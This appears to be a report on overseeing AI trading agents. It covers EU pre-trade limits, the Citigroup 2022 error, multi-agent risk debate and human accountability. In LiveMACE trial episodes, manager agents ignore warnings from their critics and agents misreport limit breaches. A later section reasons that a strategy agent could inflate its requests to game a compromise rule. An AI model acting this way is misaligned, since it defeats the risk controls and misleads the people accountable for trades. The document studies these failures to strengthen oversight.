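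These limits only partly protect a retail customer, because they exist mainly to protect the broker and the market. An agent with 20,000 dollars in a cash account could put all of it into one volatile share without exceeding any credit threshold. A customer who wants to prevent this needs a tighter limit of their own.

### Hard blocks, soft blocks and who sets them

EU firms that trade by algorithm must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks. In the example, the fund could set a soft block at 5 million euros, the level at which its mandate requires approval, and a hard block at 10 million.

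A trader may not bypass a hard block by getting a colleague's consent or splitting the order. If the limit is wrong, the firm has to review and change it, involving its risk and compliance staff. ESMA expects trading, risk and compliance staff to set the limits together, with support from IT. Traders know how large a normal order is, but they have a reason to want higher limits. The PRA found that equity derivatives traders at Citigroup changed a maximum-value setting 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval.

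ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as entering the order again. That slows down a hurried person, but a language model can easily re-enter an order. A soft block doesn't restrain an agent that can override it, so the warning has to go to a person and the order has to wait until that person responds.

ESMA wants firms to set their limits using quantitative data and to consider the type of trading, the instruments and venues, price levels, liquidity, volatility and their tolerance for risk. The calculation is easy for a fixed-rule rebalancer. If equities jumped by 30 percent from their target weight, the fund would need to sell about 7.6 million euros' worth, so a 10 million euro limit leaves room for any plausible order.

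Firms must also consider the full range of signals that could drive an algorithm, including those from technologies that can give different outputs for the same input. ESMA mentions reinforcement learning and generative AI as examples. If an AI model sets the fund's target weights, those weights could require selling all 66 million euros of equities, even if every order in the past year was below 3 million. In that case, past orders are a weak guide for setting limits, and the owner has to start from the largest mistaken trade the fund can afford.

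Firms must test the controls before first use, after a major change to the algorithm that contains them, and after an incident or market upheaval that casts doubt on them. ESMA considers it good practice to test after every recalibration too. It expects firms to count how often each control triggers. A limit may be too loose if it never triggers, and staff may get used to clicking through it if it triggers every day.

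### Citigroup's 444 billion dollar basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The firm's system let traders enter either the value of a basket of shares or the number of units of an index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the system created a $444 billion basket with orders in 349 stocks. No AI was involved, but an agent filling in the same form could make the same mistake.

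The trader checked one field to confirm the basket's value. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, that field relied on a price feed that was unavailable, so the system used a default price of minus 1. The field therefore showed minus 58 million, which looked right to the trader. Other fields on the screen showed the correct value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The list mixed hard and soft blocks. The trader could override all the soft blocks at once without reading them, and did. The soft block on baskets above 100 million dollars had triggered, but without price data it showed only the message "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box that gave the value of the remaining orders as about 196 billion dollars.

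| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Entered | 349 | 444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks on individual stocks | 58 | 248 billion |
| Not accepted by the execution system | 7 | 7 billion |
| Suspended after trading had begun | 242 | 163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | 24.6 billion |
| Sold before cancellation | 283, in part | 1.4 billion |

The execution system rejected seven orders because of missing data and closed markets. It accepted the other 284, worth 189 billion dollars, and a VWAP algorithm began to sell them in small pieces over the day. That slow schedule limited the damage about as much as any control did. When the trader cancelled the basket at 09:10, about 14 minutes after the selling began, the algorithm had sold less than 1 percent of the 189 billion.

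Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4 percent from its previous close within five minutes. The FCA says only that the fall coincided with the trades. Free Malaysia Today's *Citi fined £62mil after UK trader triggered 2022 flash crash* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the selloff at one point wiped out 300 billion euros of market value. Citigroup lost 48 million dollars.

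The most important missing control was a hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, and its limit was 4 billion dollars by 2022, but the bank had not extended it to London. A hard block on orders above 95 percent of a stock's average daily volume would also have stopped the whole basket, but in London it covered only orders that bypassed the execution algorithms.

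Other controls were too loose. The hard block on each stock was set at $2 billion until Citigroup cut it to $250 million three days after the incident. Another control suspended trading in a stock after a large price move. Staff had raised its threshold from 5 to 15 percent during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

Live monitoring did not make up for these gaps. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. Another team's system filtered out most of the alerts it received, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the cancellation. The trader had found the error alone while checking positions. The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time, when following an order through all of them could have exposed the gaps.

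The FCA fined the firm 27.8 million pounds and the PRA fined it 33.9 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. The PRA's penalty also covered weaknesses dating back to 2018 that it had repeatedly warned the firm about. 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the PRA, describes the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

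Citigroup added a hard block in London on baskets above 4 billion dollars 11 days after the incident. The block would have stopped this basket, but its limit is about 69 times the size of the trade the trader intended. An order 20 times too large, at 1.16 billion dollars, would pass. Catching an error of that size depends on the tighter limits for individual stocks, or on someone reading a soft block warning that shows the correct figure.

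### Execution layers that hold back an agent's orders

Researchers have built similar controls for AI agents that trade cryptocurrency. Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues (2026), in *Execution Is the New Attack Surface*, propose a layer between the agent and the exchange that can allow an order, reduce it or block it. It sets a budget for exposure and leverage, limits slippage (the gap between the expected price and the price obtained), and enforces a cooling-off period between trades. The budget shrinks when markets are volatile, when the account is losing money, or when the software behind the order comes from a doubtful source:

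budget = default budget × market factor × account factor × trust factor

In one example, an agent asks for leverage of 5 when the default cap is 3. Extreme market conditions cut the cap to a third, which is 1, and low trust halves that to 0.5. The layer then raises the cap to its practical minimum of 1, so the low trust has no effect on leverage. It does reduce the size of the position, which falls to 20 percent of the default. The agent must also wait 120 seconds before trading again.

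The researchers replayed three months of Bitcoin and Ether futures prices from late 2025, mixing a strategy's normal orders with attempts to break its limits. They compared the layer against two alternatives, no limits and ordinary fixed limits.

| Version | Maximum drawdown | Forbidden attempts that got through | Legitimate orders blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 46.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed limits | 11.8% | 88.5% | 1.1% |
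| Adjustable budget | 3.3% | 76.0% | 0% |
| Budget and cooling-off | 3.6% | 75.9% | 0% |
| Full layer | 3.2% | 72.8% | 0% |

Ordinary fixed limits accounted for about four fifths of the reduction in drawdown. The cooling-off period contributed almost nothing in this test. Part of the improvement probably came just from taking smaller positions, which reduce the losses of a losing strategy. The strategy lost money on average in every version with a reported mean return.

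In the weakest result, nearly three quarters of forbidden attempts still got through the full layer. Borjigin and colleagues say that it usually caught orders above a cap or on an unauthorised venue, and that most of the successful attempts depended on timing or market conditions. They had tuned the layer to tolerate a success rate of up to 80 percent for forbidden attempts, so that it would not block legitimate orders. An owner could choose stricter settings, but these would interfere more with legitimate orders. The test simulated a single period, and three of the researchers work for a trading firm, so the figures need to be confirmed in live trading elsewhere.

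### What limits cannot catch

A stop-loss can come too late if the agent has to trigger it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviews 15 research systems and finds that all of them have to wait for a language model's output, which can delay a stop-loss until the loss has grown. Some agents in the second fleet that Barton and colleagues studied ran only every 15 minutes, so they could have missed the whole five-minute fall of May 2022. Placing the stop with the broker or exchange when the position opens avoids these delays, although the price can still jump past the stop in a fast-moving market.

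Limits on one account also don't reflect what other accounts are doing. In the first fleet, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. A purchase that is small for one account can be part of a surge in buying that moves the price against all of them, and only the platform can see that surge.

Limits also do not prevent a series of bad trades that are each permitted. The fund's mandate allows 20 million euros of turnover a year, and its price collar allows prices up to 3 percent worse than the last trade. An agent that used the full turnover and always traded at the worst allowed price could lose 600,000 euros a year without breaching either limit. In the first fleet, which had checks between the model and each trade, the median account ended the 21 days with about half its starting value. The tokens were speculative, and each trade cost 2.3 percent in fees.

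A small trade in the wrong direction is just as hard to stop. Suppose the agent confuses the two sides of the fund's rebalancing, buying 2.4 million euros of equities and selling the same amount of bonds. Both orders are below the 5 million euro soft block, turnover is 4.8 million, and equities rise to 64.5 percent of the portfolio, just inside the 65 percent limit. The trades would pass every control described above. For plain rebalancing, the fund can add a rule that each trade must bring the weights closer to their targets. That rule works only while the targets are fixed. If an AI model also chooses them, a bad trade can pass because it brings the weights closer to a badly chosen target.

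## Dividing decisions between strategy agents and risk agents

An agent can stay within every order and exposure limit and still buy equities when the fund needs to sell them. A second AI model that compared the proposed trade with the fund's mandate might notice the mistake. Several research systems therefore split the decision between a strategy agent and a risk agent that challenges its proposals. The benefit depends on how the system settles disagreements and on how often both agents make the same mistake.

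### How agents settle a trade

Suppose the fund lets AI models choose its target weights. The strategy agent proposes buying 10 million euros of equities and gives its reasons. The risk agent receives the proposal, the current holdings and market data. It calls tools that estimate the possible losses, then replies that it would accept a purchase of 4 million. The software then adds each agent's message to the other's input and runs the models again, usually for a preset number of rounds.

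If the agents still disagree, the system needs a rule for producing an order. A judge, usually another language model, can read the exchange and decide. Alternatively, several agents can vote, a formula can set a compromise between the two proposed amounts, or the risk agent can have a veto.

These rules let different errors through. Suppose each agent wrongly approves 10 percent of bad trades and wrongly refuses 10 percent of good ones, and that the agents' errors are independent:

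| Rule | Bad trades that go ahead | Good trades refused |
|---|---|---|
| One agent decides | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of three agents | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Any of three agents can veto | 0.1% | 27.1% |

A veto makes sense when a bad trade would cost far more than a missed opportunity. A judge's error rate is harder to predict, because it depends on how the judge responds to the arguments it reads.

### Who can stop a trade in four designs

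*TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an early design modelled on a trading firm. Analyst agents write reports on a company's accounts, news coverage, social media sentiment and share price. One researcher agent argues for investing and another argues against it, and a facilitator agent selects the prevailing view. A trader agent then proposes a trade. Three risk agents discuss it from risk-seeking, neutral and cautious positions, so only one has the job of arguing for less risk. The risk agents can only advise, and a fund manager agent, also a language model, decides what to adjust and approves the trade.

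In *HedgeAgents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), there is no separate risk agent. Three analyst agents trade Bitcoin, US shares and currencies, and a manager agent oversees the risk of the whole portfolio. Every 30 days, the analysts report their profits and request budgets. The manager estimates future returns, and an optimiser looks for the budget weights with the highest score:

score = expected return − a × portfolio risk − b × average loss in the worst cases

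The constants a and b determine how heavily risk counts. If a market moves by more than 5 percent in a day or 10 percent over three days, the manager calls an emergency meeting. The affected analyst explains its holdings and its plan, the other agents suggest changes, and the analyst revises the plan. The manager can restrain an analyst by limiting the analyst's budget, but the suggestions made in an emergency meeting are only advice.

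*QuantAgents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with a separate risk agent that trades shares in the Nasdaq-100 index. The system calculates a risk score from the portfolio's sensitivity to the market, its liquidity, its largest sector holding and its volatility. A score above 0.75 triggers a meeting in which the risk agent reports on possible losses, a second agent runs a stress test and a third assesses market sentiment. A manager agent then decides what to do, and it can keep the position as it is despite the high score.

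*The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes a system of 44 agents that sets a fund's long-term target weights. Twenty-one of the agents each propose a portfolio built by a different method, such as holding equal amounts of every asset. A risk officer agent writes a report on each candidate but has no vote. Each of the 21 agents reviews two of the others' proposals and can read all 42 reviews before voting. An agent gives its five favourites between 5 and 1 points and takes 2 points from the one it considers worst. These votes count for 40 percent of the ranking, and calculated measures of performance and risk make up the rest. The five highest-ranked agents then revise their proposals, and a deciding agent combines the candidates into one portfolio.

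The vote does not bind the deciding agent. In an illustrative run in March 2026, the candidate with the most votes received 3.1 percent of the final mix, while the candidate ranked 19th received 11.1 percent, the largest share. The deciding agent had chosen a formula that favours portfolios close to the average of all 21 candidates. Ang and colleagues defend the difference as intentional. They want the vote to screen out flawed proposals and bring out dissent, and they want the final combination to be robust. In this run, however, the vote did not screen out any candidates, and even one that 18 agents had marked as the worst received some weight.

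The risk officer enforces two hard constraints, a list of permitted assets and a 6 percent ceiling on tracking error, which measures how far returns may stray from a benchmark portfolio's. It can only flag deviations from other targets. The final portfolio missed two of these targets, with expected volatility of 7.5 percent, below the range of 8 to 12 percent, and a simulated drawdown of 25.6 percent, just over the 25 percent limit. A human investment committee reads about such deviations in a memo and can reject the portfolio.

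| Design | Who assesses risk | Can the risk agent stop a trade? |
|---|---|---|
| TradingAgents | Three risk agents | No; the fund manager agent decides |
| HedgeAgents | The manager agent | No separate risk agent; the manager controls budgets |
| QuantAgents | One risk agent | No; the manager agent decides |
| The Self-Driving Portfolio | A risk officer agent | Only a portfolio that breaks one of two hard constraints |

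Even the risk officer's power may be weaker than a hard block, because Ang and colleagues also describe compliance with the fund's policy as an instruction to the deciding agent, which the agent may not follow.

### Tests that remove the risk discussion

The main experiments on TradingAgents cannot show whether the risk agents helped. Xiao and colleagues compared the whole system with a buy-and-hold strategy and four simple trading rules over three months of 2024, but not with a single language-model agent or a version without the risk team. TradingAgents returned 26.6 percent on Apple shares, compared with 2.1 percent for the best rule. On Google and Amazon shares, some of the simple rules had smaller drawdowns than TradingAgents.

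The HedgeAgents and QuantAgents teams came closer by removing one meeting at a time. Both tests were backtests covering 2021 to 2023.

| System and version | Annual return | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| HedgeAgents, complete | 71.6% | 14.2% or 8.7% |
| HedgeAgents without the emergency meeting | 59.8% | 24.4% |
| QuantAgents, complete | 58.7% | 16.9% |
| QuantAgents without the risk alert meeting | 52.7% | 21.9% |

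The HedgeAgents paper gives two different drawdowns for the complete system. Its text reports that removing the meeting increased the drawdown by about 72 percent, to 24.4 percent, which is consistent with a drawdown of 14.2 percent for the complete system. The drawdown was much worse without the meeting whichever figure is used. The return was also lower, so the risk discussion did not reduce profit in these tests.

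Neither the HedgeAgents test nor the QuantAgents test removed a risk agent. HedgeAgents has no separate risk agent, and the one in QuantAgents still attended two weekly meetings. Removing a meeting also removes a round of analysis, which might have helped regardless of its subject. A better comparison would replace the risk meeting with an equally long meeting on another subject.

Both systems also beat FinAgent, a single-agent system. In the QuantAgents test, FinAgent had an annual return of 45.3 percent and a drawdown of 38.5 percent. But QuantAgents and FinAgent differ in their tools, memory and trading strategies, not only in the number of agents. Another weakness of the backtests is that the language models may have learned about the test period in training, a possibility that the QuantAgents team acknowledges.

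That team also reports live trading from late 2024 to early 2025, with returns of 112 percent in mainland Chinese shares and 98 percent in Hong Kong shares. The system held 36 risk alert meetings in the first market and 46 in the second. These results are for the complete system, so they don't measure how much the meetings contributed.

### Groups and single agents at live prices

*LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams of agents more directly. From 13 April to 13 May 2026, language models traded six cryptocurrencies and 17 US shares at live prices with simulated money. Each account started with $10,000, and the agents made decisions every four hours. Each model had one account run by a single agent and another run by a team, in which a manager agent could consult specialists in trading, news, calculation, analysis and criticism before passing its plan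 to an execution agent.

The critic was the nearest equivalent to a risk agent. Its job was to challenge the plan, suggest risk controls and list the conditions that should rule out the trade. But the manager did not have to consult the critic or follow its advice.

The table gives the group's result minus the single agent's, in percentage points. Tail loss is the average loss in an account's worst periods.

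| Model | Return | Maximum drawdown | Tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +2.45 | +0.93 | +0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +3.72 | +0.25 | +0.26 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | +2.57 | +0.49 | +0.26 |
| Qwen3-Max | −4.39 | +2.85 | +0.26 |

The groups earned more with three of the four models, but drawdowns and tail losses were worse with all four. One would hope for the opposite from adding a critic. However, this is weak evidence about critics in general, because each model had only one pair of accounts and the test lasted a month.

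The agents' standing instructions may also explain part of the difference. The single agents were told to keep drawdowns below 5 percent and to reduce risk after two losses in a row. The manager had no such targets and was encouraged to carry out several recommended trades at once.

A fifth model, Grok-4.20, is missing from the group results because its group account never completed the test. In one response, the model requested 1,363 tool calls, nearly all for the same function. Excluding the account makes sense when comparing returns, but an owner choosing a design should count the unfinished test as a failure.

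Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which a group did better than its paired single agent. On 16 April, the group's GPT-5.4 manager consulted only the trading specialist, not the critic, then closed a position in the cryptocurrency Solana and bought one share each of Nvidia and Apple. Over the next 24 hours, the group's account gained 3.63 percent and the single agent's gained 1.28 percent. The two new shares together rose by about 10 dollars, or 0.1 percent of the account, so most of the group's gain must have come from positions it already held.

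In another episode, the manager cited warnings without acting on them. On 11 May, the trading specialist in the Qwen3-Max group proposed buying Ether and Solana with leverage of 2. The news specialist reported money leaving the crypto market and an inflation announcement that could move prices. The analyst recommended smaller positions, and the critic proposed cutting leverage to 1.5 and buying only half the planned amount. The manager asked the trading specialist for a second opinion, then opened both positions with leverage of 2. It cited all five pieces of evidence but followed the trading specialist's renewed recommendation. Over the next 24 hours, the group lost 0.08 percent while the single agent gained 0.64 percent.

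Single episodes like these prove little, because the researchers picked them as illustrations and a day's price movement can make a poor decision profitable or a good one unprofitable. The 11 May episode still shows a problem with judging a group by its written record. That decision received full marks on the study's collaboration score, which measures how many roles take part and how much of their evidence the manager cites. An owner would learn more by recording the size of each order before and after the risk review. If the review almost never changes an order, it is probably doing little to control risk.

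### When both agents make the same mistake

A risk agent is most useful when it catches errors that the strategy agent misses. Suppose each agent fails to recognise 10 percent of bad trades. The share that both miss is:

both miss = p² + correlation × p × (1 − p)

If each agent misses 10 percent of bad trades (p = 0.1) and their errors are independent, 1 percent of bad trades get past both agents. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, that share rises to 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.064, or 6.4 percent.

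The strategy agent misses 100 out of 1,000 bad trades. An independent risk agent catches 90 of those 100, but one with correlated errors catches only 36. Testing each agent separately would not reveal the difference, because both risk agents miss 10 percent of bad trades overall. The owner has to test the strategy and risk agents on the same bad trades and count how many both miss.

Strategy and risk agents can make the same errors if they run on the same language model or rely on the same faulty price feed. They can also influence each other. A risk agent that reads a persuasive case for a trade before assessing it may be less likely to object than one that sees only the proposed order.

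Ang and colleagues warn that if all their agents use the same model, 21 apparently different methods could amount to "a single hidden bet". They suggest using models from several companies and mixing in conventional optimisers. Because the 21 agents already call conventional code to build the portfolios, Ang and colleagues think the danger lies mainly in the steps where language models make judgements. They do not measure how correlated the agents' errors are.

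In the March vote, the winning candidate received 96 points out of a possible 100, so at least 16 of the other 20 agents must have ranked it first. It may have been the best proposal, but such strong agreement could also come from shared training, or from conformity, since every agent could read all the reviews before voting. Collecting votes before and after the agents read the reviews would help separate these explanations.

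Using models from different companies does not guarantee independent errors. In another part of the LiveMACE study, Zhao and colleagues gave single agents a rule that no asset could exceed 15 percent of the account. GPT-5.4 had 13.66 percent in Solana and reasoned that buying another $600 worth would stay under the limit. But $600 was roughly 6 percent of its account of about $10,000, and a checking program calculated the total as 19.44 percent. Qwen3-Max made a similar mistake, requesting a Solana order worth 15 percent of its account when it already held almost 13 percent.

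In these cases, two trading agents made the same kind of error at live prices. Each agent was working alone, so the cases do not show a risk agent approving a strategy agent's bad trade because both made the same error. The rush of crypto accounts into one token, described earlier, involved real money, but agents can buy the same thing without all being wrong.

The evidence on persuasion is weaker. The trading specialist's second recommendation may have persuaded the Qwen3-Max manager, or the manager may have favoured the trade from the start and asked again to get support for it. To tell which, researchers would have to run the same decision many times with and without the second recommendation.

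### How compromise rewards inflated requests

A compromise seems fair, but it can give the strategy agent a reason to ask for too much. In the earlier example, the strategy agent wants to buy 10 million euros of equities and the risk agent would accept 4 million. If the system takes the midpoint, the fund buys 7 million:

(10 + 4) ÷ 2 = 7

If the strategy agent asks for 16 million instead, it gets the 10 million it wanted:

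(16 + 4) ÷ 2 = 10

The risk agent's view has not changed, but it no longer affects the trade. To bring the result back to 7 million, the risk agent would have to request a sale of 2 million, which is not its honest assessment either.

An agent could learn to inflate its requests without any plan to deceive. Suppose the system rewards the strategy agent for returns and shows it the most successful past cases before each decision. In a rising market, larger requests lead to larger positions and higher profits, so these cases will encourage more large requests. Budget meetings like those in HedgeAgents could create a similar incentive, because an analyst whose report leads the manager to expect higher returns can receive more money.

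The prediction that trading agents will inflate their requests comes from the arithmetic, and the main results for the four designs and LiveMACE do not measure whether they do. An owner could test it by replacing the midpoint rule with a judge and checking whether the requests shrink.

Taking the smaller of the two amounts removes the strategy agent's incentive to inflate its request. The fund would buy 4 million euros of equities whether the strategy agent asked for 10 million or 16 million. But an overcautious risk agent could then keep every purchase too small. A cap on the final order is less restrictive. With a cap of 8 million, the inflated request would increase the order by 1 million instead of 3 million.

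### Debate or a fixed veto

The argument for debate is that agents can consider information that fixed limits don't cover. Ang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Du and colleagues in which language models answered more accurately after criticising and revising one another's responses. A third LiveMACE episode shows how this might work in trading. On 14 April, the trading specialist in the Gemini group recommended increasing a leveraged Bitcoin position to 45 percent of the account's balance. The news specialist warned that tax payments due the next day could draw money out of the market, and the critic objected that 68 percent of the portfolio was already in leveraged crypto. The manager left the Bitcoin position unchanged, closed the Solana position and halved the Ether position.

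In that case, the specialists' arguments changed the trades in more detail than a refusal could have. Zhao and colleagues give no paired result for the episode, so it does not show that the changes made money or avoided a loss.

A fixed veto takes effect whether or not anyone agrees with it, and the owner can test it beforehand and calculate the largest order it will allow. A risk agent's objection offers no such assurance if a manager agent can override it. In the Qwen3-Max episode, the manager sent the same idea back to the trading specialist after the critic had reviewed the plan, although its instructions advised against this and recommended finishing or making a conservative adjustment instead.

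LiveMACE (Zhao et al.) supports the same argument. It gave five models a set of mandatory trading rules as instructions and used a program to check their decisions. Pass rates ranged from 61 percent for Qwen3-Max to 89 percent for Gemini-3.1-Pro. The agents often had the rule right but miscalculated, an error that ordinary code can avoid.

A risk agent can also report a breach that hasn't happened. On 19 April, DeepSeek-V3.2 reported that its Ether and Solana holdings had exceeded the 15 percent limit, although the checking program found no violation. It then sold some of both in response. Such mistakes are a reason to let a risk agent hold up a trade but not place trades of its own.

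A veto can also do harm, because a smaller trade is not always safer. If a risk agent blocks or shrinks the fund's equity sale after a price rise, the fund is left with more risk than its owner chose. Like a hard block, a veto has to cover the sale and the bond purchase together. A blocked trade should go promptly to the person accountable for the account.

Debate and fixed checks work best in sequence, as in AgenticAITA, where agents debate first and fixed checks are then applied to the resulting orders. Debate takes time and money. TradingAgents, for example, needs 11 language-model calls and more than 20 tool calls for each decision. That may be worthwhile when AI models are choosing new target weights, but when the weights are fixed, code can calculate the trade without debate.

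## Keeping people accountable for trades that agents negotiate

Several AI agents may settle the size of a trade between them without any person choosing the amount, but EU rules still require people to watch the result. Under Article 16 of RTS 6, the trader in charge of the algorithm must monitor a firm's algorithmic trading in real time, and so must either the risk management function or a separate risk control function. A firm that already runs a risk agent may be tempted to count it as the second monitor.

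### Whether a risk agent can be independent

Under ESMA's three tests of independence, the risk function must not report to the trader, must have the powers, tools and procedures to challenge the trader, and must take no direct part in the trader's activity. ESMA says, for example, that the head of a trading desk is not independent of the desk's traders and that an IT department lacks the means to challenge them.

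ESMA wrote these tests with people and departments in mind, and neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI. Applying the tests to a risk agent is therefore an inference, and a supervisor might disagree. A program has no line manager, so the nearest equivalent of a reporting line is who controls it, meaning who writes its instructions, picks its model and can switch it off.

| What the risk agent shares with the strategy agent | No reporting line | Power and tools to challenge | No part in the trading |
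|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (the underlying language model) | Passes, unless the desk chooses the model | Weakened, because both may miss the same errors | Passes |
| Context (the text both agents receive) | Passes, unless the desk controls the text | Fails if the strategy agent's account is its only evidence | Doubtful if its replies shape the next proposal |
| Deciding agent | Fails if the desk controls the deciding agent | Fails if the deciding agent can overrule it | Fails if its figure helps set the order |

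Agents that share a base model can still meet the tests as written, just as ESMA does not disqualify human traders and risk managers who have read the same textbooks and use the same price data. But the firm could still have a poor monitor, because a second monitor is meant to catch what the first one misses, and agents with correlated errors tend to miss the same bad trades.

A shared context is more damaging if the risk agent's only information about the trade is the strategy agent's description of it. A human risk manager who could read the trader's emails but not the trading book would have the same problem. The firm can fix this by giving the risk agent its own access to prices, holdings and limits.

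Sharing a deciding agent causes the most trouble. If the desk controls the deciding agent, the risk agent only advises the desk, because the deciding agent can dismiss any objection. If the deciding agent instead compromises between the desk's figure and the risk agent's, the risk agent helps set the size of the order. ESMA lists adjusting trading in response to risk measures among the activities that determine an order's parameters, so a risk agent that does this seems to be part of the trading algorithm. The firm would then have to monitor the risk agent too, and could hardly rely on it to monitor the algorithm.

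A veto fits the tests better, because the risk agent can stop a trade without proposing another, much as a hard block does. Even if the independent risk function owns this agent, chooses its model and data, and keeps the traders from changing it, the agent is better described as a tool of the risk function than as the function itself, since someone still has to question the trader and decide whether to use the kill switch. ESMA also expects a firm that outsources risk management to keep a designated internal function involved in setting its pre-trade controls. A firm that cannot hand that job entirely to another company's risk managers probably cannot hand it entirely to a language model either.

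If the trading desk configures a risk agent and a deciding agent can overrule it, the risk agent is a tool of the desk. It may well improve the desk's trades, but the firm still needs its second monitor.

### Who owns a negotiated trade

FMSB holds that human coders, traders and managers must answer for what a machine does, as they do in manual and electronic trading. In its example of AI market-makers, each agent has a code owner and a business owner who oversees its use and risk. Three negotiating agents could therefore have six owners, none of whom is responsible for how the agents' figures are combined into one order. The firm also needs to make someone responsible for that step, and the right person depends on how the agents settle their disagreements.

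| Arrangement | What determines the order | Named owner | What the owner must see | What the owner must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The deciding agent's choice | Head of the trading desk | Each objection, and the order before and after it | The deciding agent's instructions |
| Compromise | The formula or judge that combines the requests | The manager who approved that method | Both agents' requests over many trades | The method of combining them |
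| Veto | The strategy agent's proposal, if the risk agent lets it pass | Head of the desk for the trade; head of risk for a refusal | Refused trades as well as completed ones | The strategy, for the desk; the grounds for refusal, for risk |

This allocation is also an inference. It follows the principle that whoever can change an outcome should answer for it.

When the risk agent only advises, the head of the desk cannot blame it for raising no objection, because the deciding agent could have chosen another trade. Responsibility is easiest to deny when the agents compromise. If a purchase of 7 million euros goes wrong, the strategy agent's owner can say that the agent proposed 10 million, and the risk agent's owner can say that it proposed 4 million. But someone approved the method that produced the 7 million figure. A veto needs two owners because blocking a trade also has consequences.

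Making someone accountable for a system achieves little if they cannot act on it. FMSB says accountable people need metrics and alerts on the system's outputs, manual and automatic ways to intervene, and enough management information to oversee it. For example, a manager who has to ask a vendor to change the compromise formula is accountable for something they don't control.

### One trade, four numbers

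Suppose the fund's record of an equity purchase shows that the strategy agent requested 10 million euros, the risk agent would accept 4 million, the deciding agent settled on 7 million, and a cap set by the firm's staff cut the order to 5 million.

| Amount | What it tells a supervisor | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | How much the strategy agent requested | Have its requests grown since the firm introduced compromise? |
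| 4 million | How much the risk agent would accept | Did it reach this figure before reading the strategy agent's case? |
| 7 million | What the negotiation produced | Did a formula or a language model choose it? |
| 5 million | The most that staff would allow | How often does the cap reduce an order, and who set it? |

The final order of 5 million euros is still 1 million, or 25 percent, above what the risk agent would accept. A supervisor who saw only that a cap had reduced the order from 7 million might conclude that the risk controls had worked.

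The risk agent may have had no effect at all. Suppose the deciding agent always takes the midpoint. If the risk agent had refused any purchase, the result would have been:

(10 + 0) ÷ 2 = 5

Given a request for 10 million euros of equities and a cap of 5 million, the fund would have bought 5 million whatever the risk agent answered between 0 and 10 million. The supervisor can discover this by recalculating the order with different answers.

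The cap, though meant to add protection, can also remove the need for human approval. Under the fund's mandate, the agents' 7 million order would have needed a person's approval, but the trimmed order, at exactly 5 million, does not. To avoid this, the fund can apply the approval rule to the amount the agents negotiated, before the cap reduces it.

### Whether written debate makes oversight easier

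Agents that negotiate in plain language leave a transcript. Ang and colleagues count this as an advantage of their 44-agent system, in which every agent must justify its output in writing. The deciding agent then writes the investment committee a memo covering the proposed portfolio, the reasons for it, the main risks, the dissenting views and any departure from the fund's policy. Committee members can read and challenge the memo even if they couldn't follow an optimiser's code.

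A language model's stated reason for a decision is itself an output of the model and may not be what caused the decision. This doubt applies to one of Ang and colleagues' own results. Their agents combined several forecasts of the return on each type of asset, then adjusted the result. They made the largest cut to the forecast for US growth shares, from 8.2 to 6.2 percent, and put most of the weight on methods that take account of high share prices. They made smaller cuts or none for cheaper markets, which fits the explanation that high prices led to the cuts. But Ang and colleagues acknowledge that the agents might simply be pessimistic about shares. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require running the agents on a period when shares were cheap, and a clean test is difficult because the models have already learned what happened next. The researchers saw no permanent pessimism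 in runs on past data, but a committee with only the agents' memo could not check this.

The committee is also reading the deciding agent's account of its own decision. In the March run described earlier, staff could repeat the calculation to check why the most popular candidate received so little weight, but they had no such check on why the deciding agent chose that weighting formula. The memo should therefore separate calculated results from the model's judgements.

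Transcripts are more reliable on narrower questions, such as what information an agent received and whether anyone warned against the trade. Comparing them with the order sizes can show that a manager agent cited warnings and then ignored them, as one did in the LiveMACE trial.

Staff can also test a stated reason by changing the facts behind it. If the risk agent will accept only 4 million euros and gives market volatility as the reason, they can rerun the same case with low volatility, repeating it many times because the agent's answers vary. If it still accepts only 4 million, volatility probably did not determine the amount. This test requires access to the original model, and Ang and colleagues note that nobody can exactly reproduce a recommendation once the supplier has retired the model behind it.

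Another danger is that the committee approves the memo without examining it. Ang and colleagues suggest requiring the committee to record its response to each departure from policy. That would at least show that someone had considered the departure, though a one-word response would be weak evidence of scrutiny.

Regulators and industry differ on how much explanations matter. ESMA says firms must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. FMSB expects such explanations to reach practical limits as models grow more complex, and prefers to focus on monitoring outputs and on independent controls. These measures can stop an oversized order without anyone knowing what caused it, but whoever has to prevent the next one needs to know where the error began.

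### Finding the agent that caused a failure

Researchers call this problem failure attribution and have studied it mostly on general tasks, such as answering questions from the web. The original benchmark, Who&When, has 184 logs of failed runs. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), human experts went through several rounds to agree on the cause of each failure. A larger successor, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's creators inserted one error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed, so they know where each error is.

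*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) tested eight methods on 1,228 failed runs from the two benchmarks. It calls an error decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, only the earliest counts.

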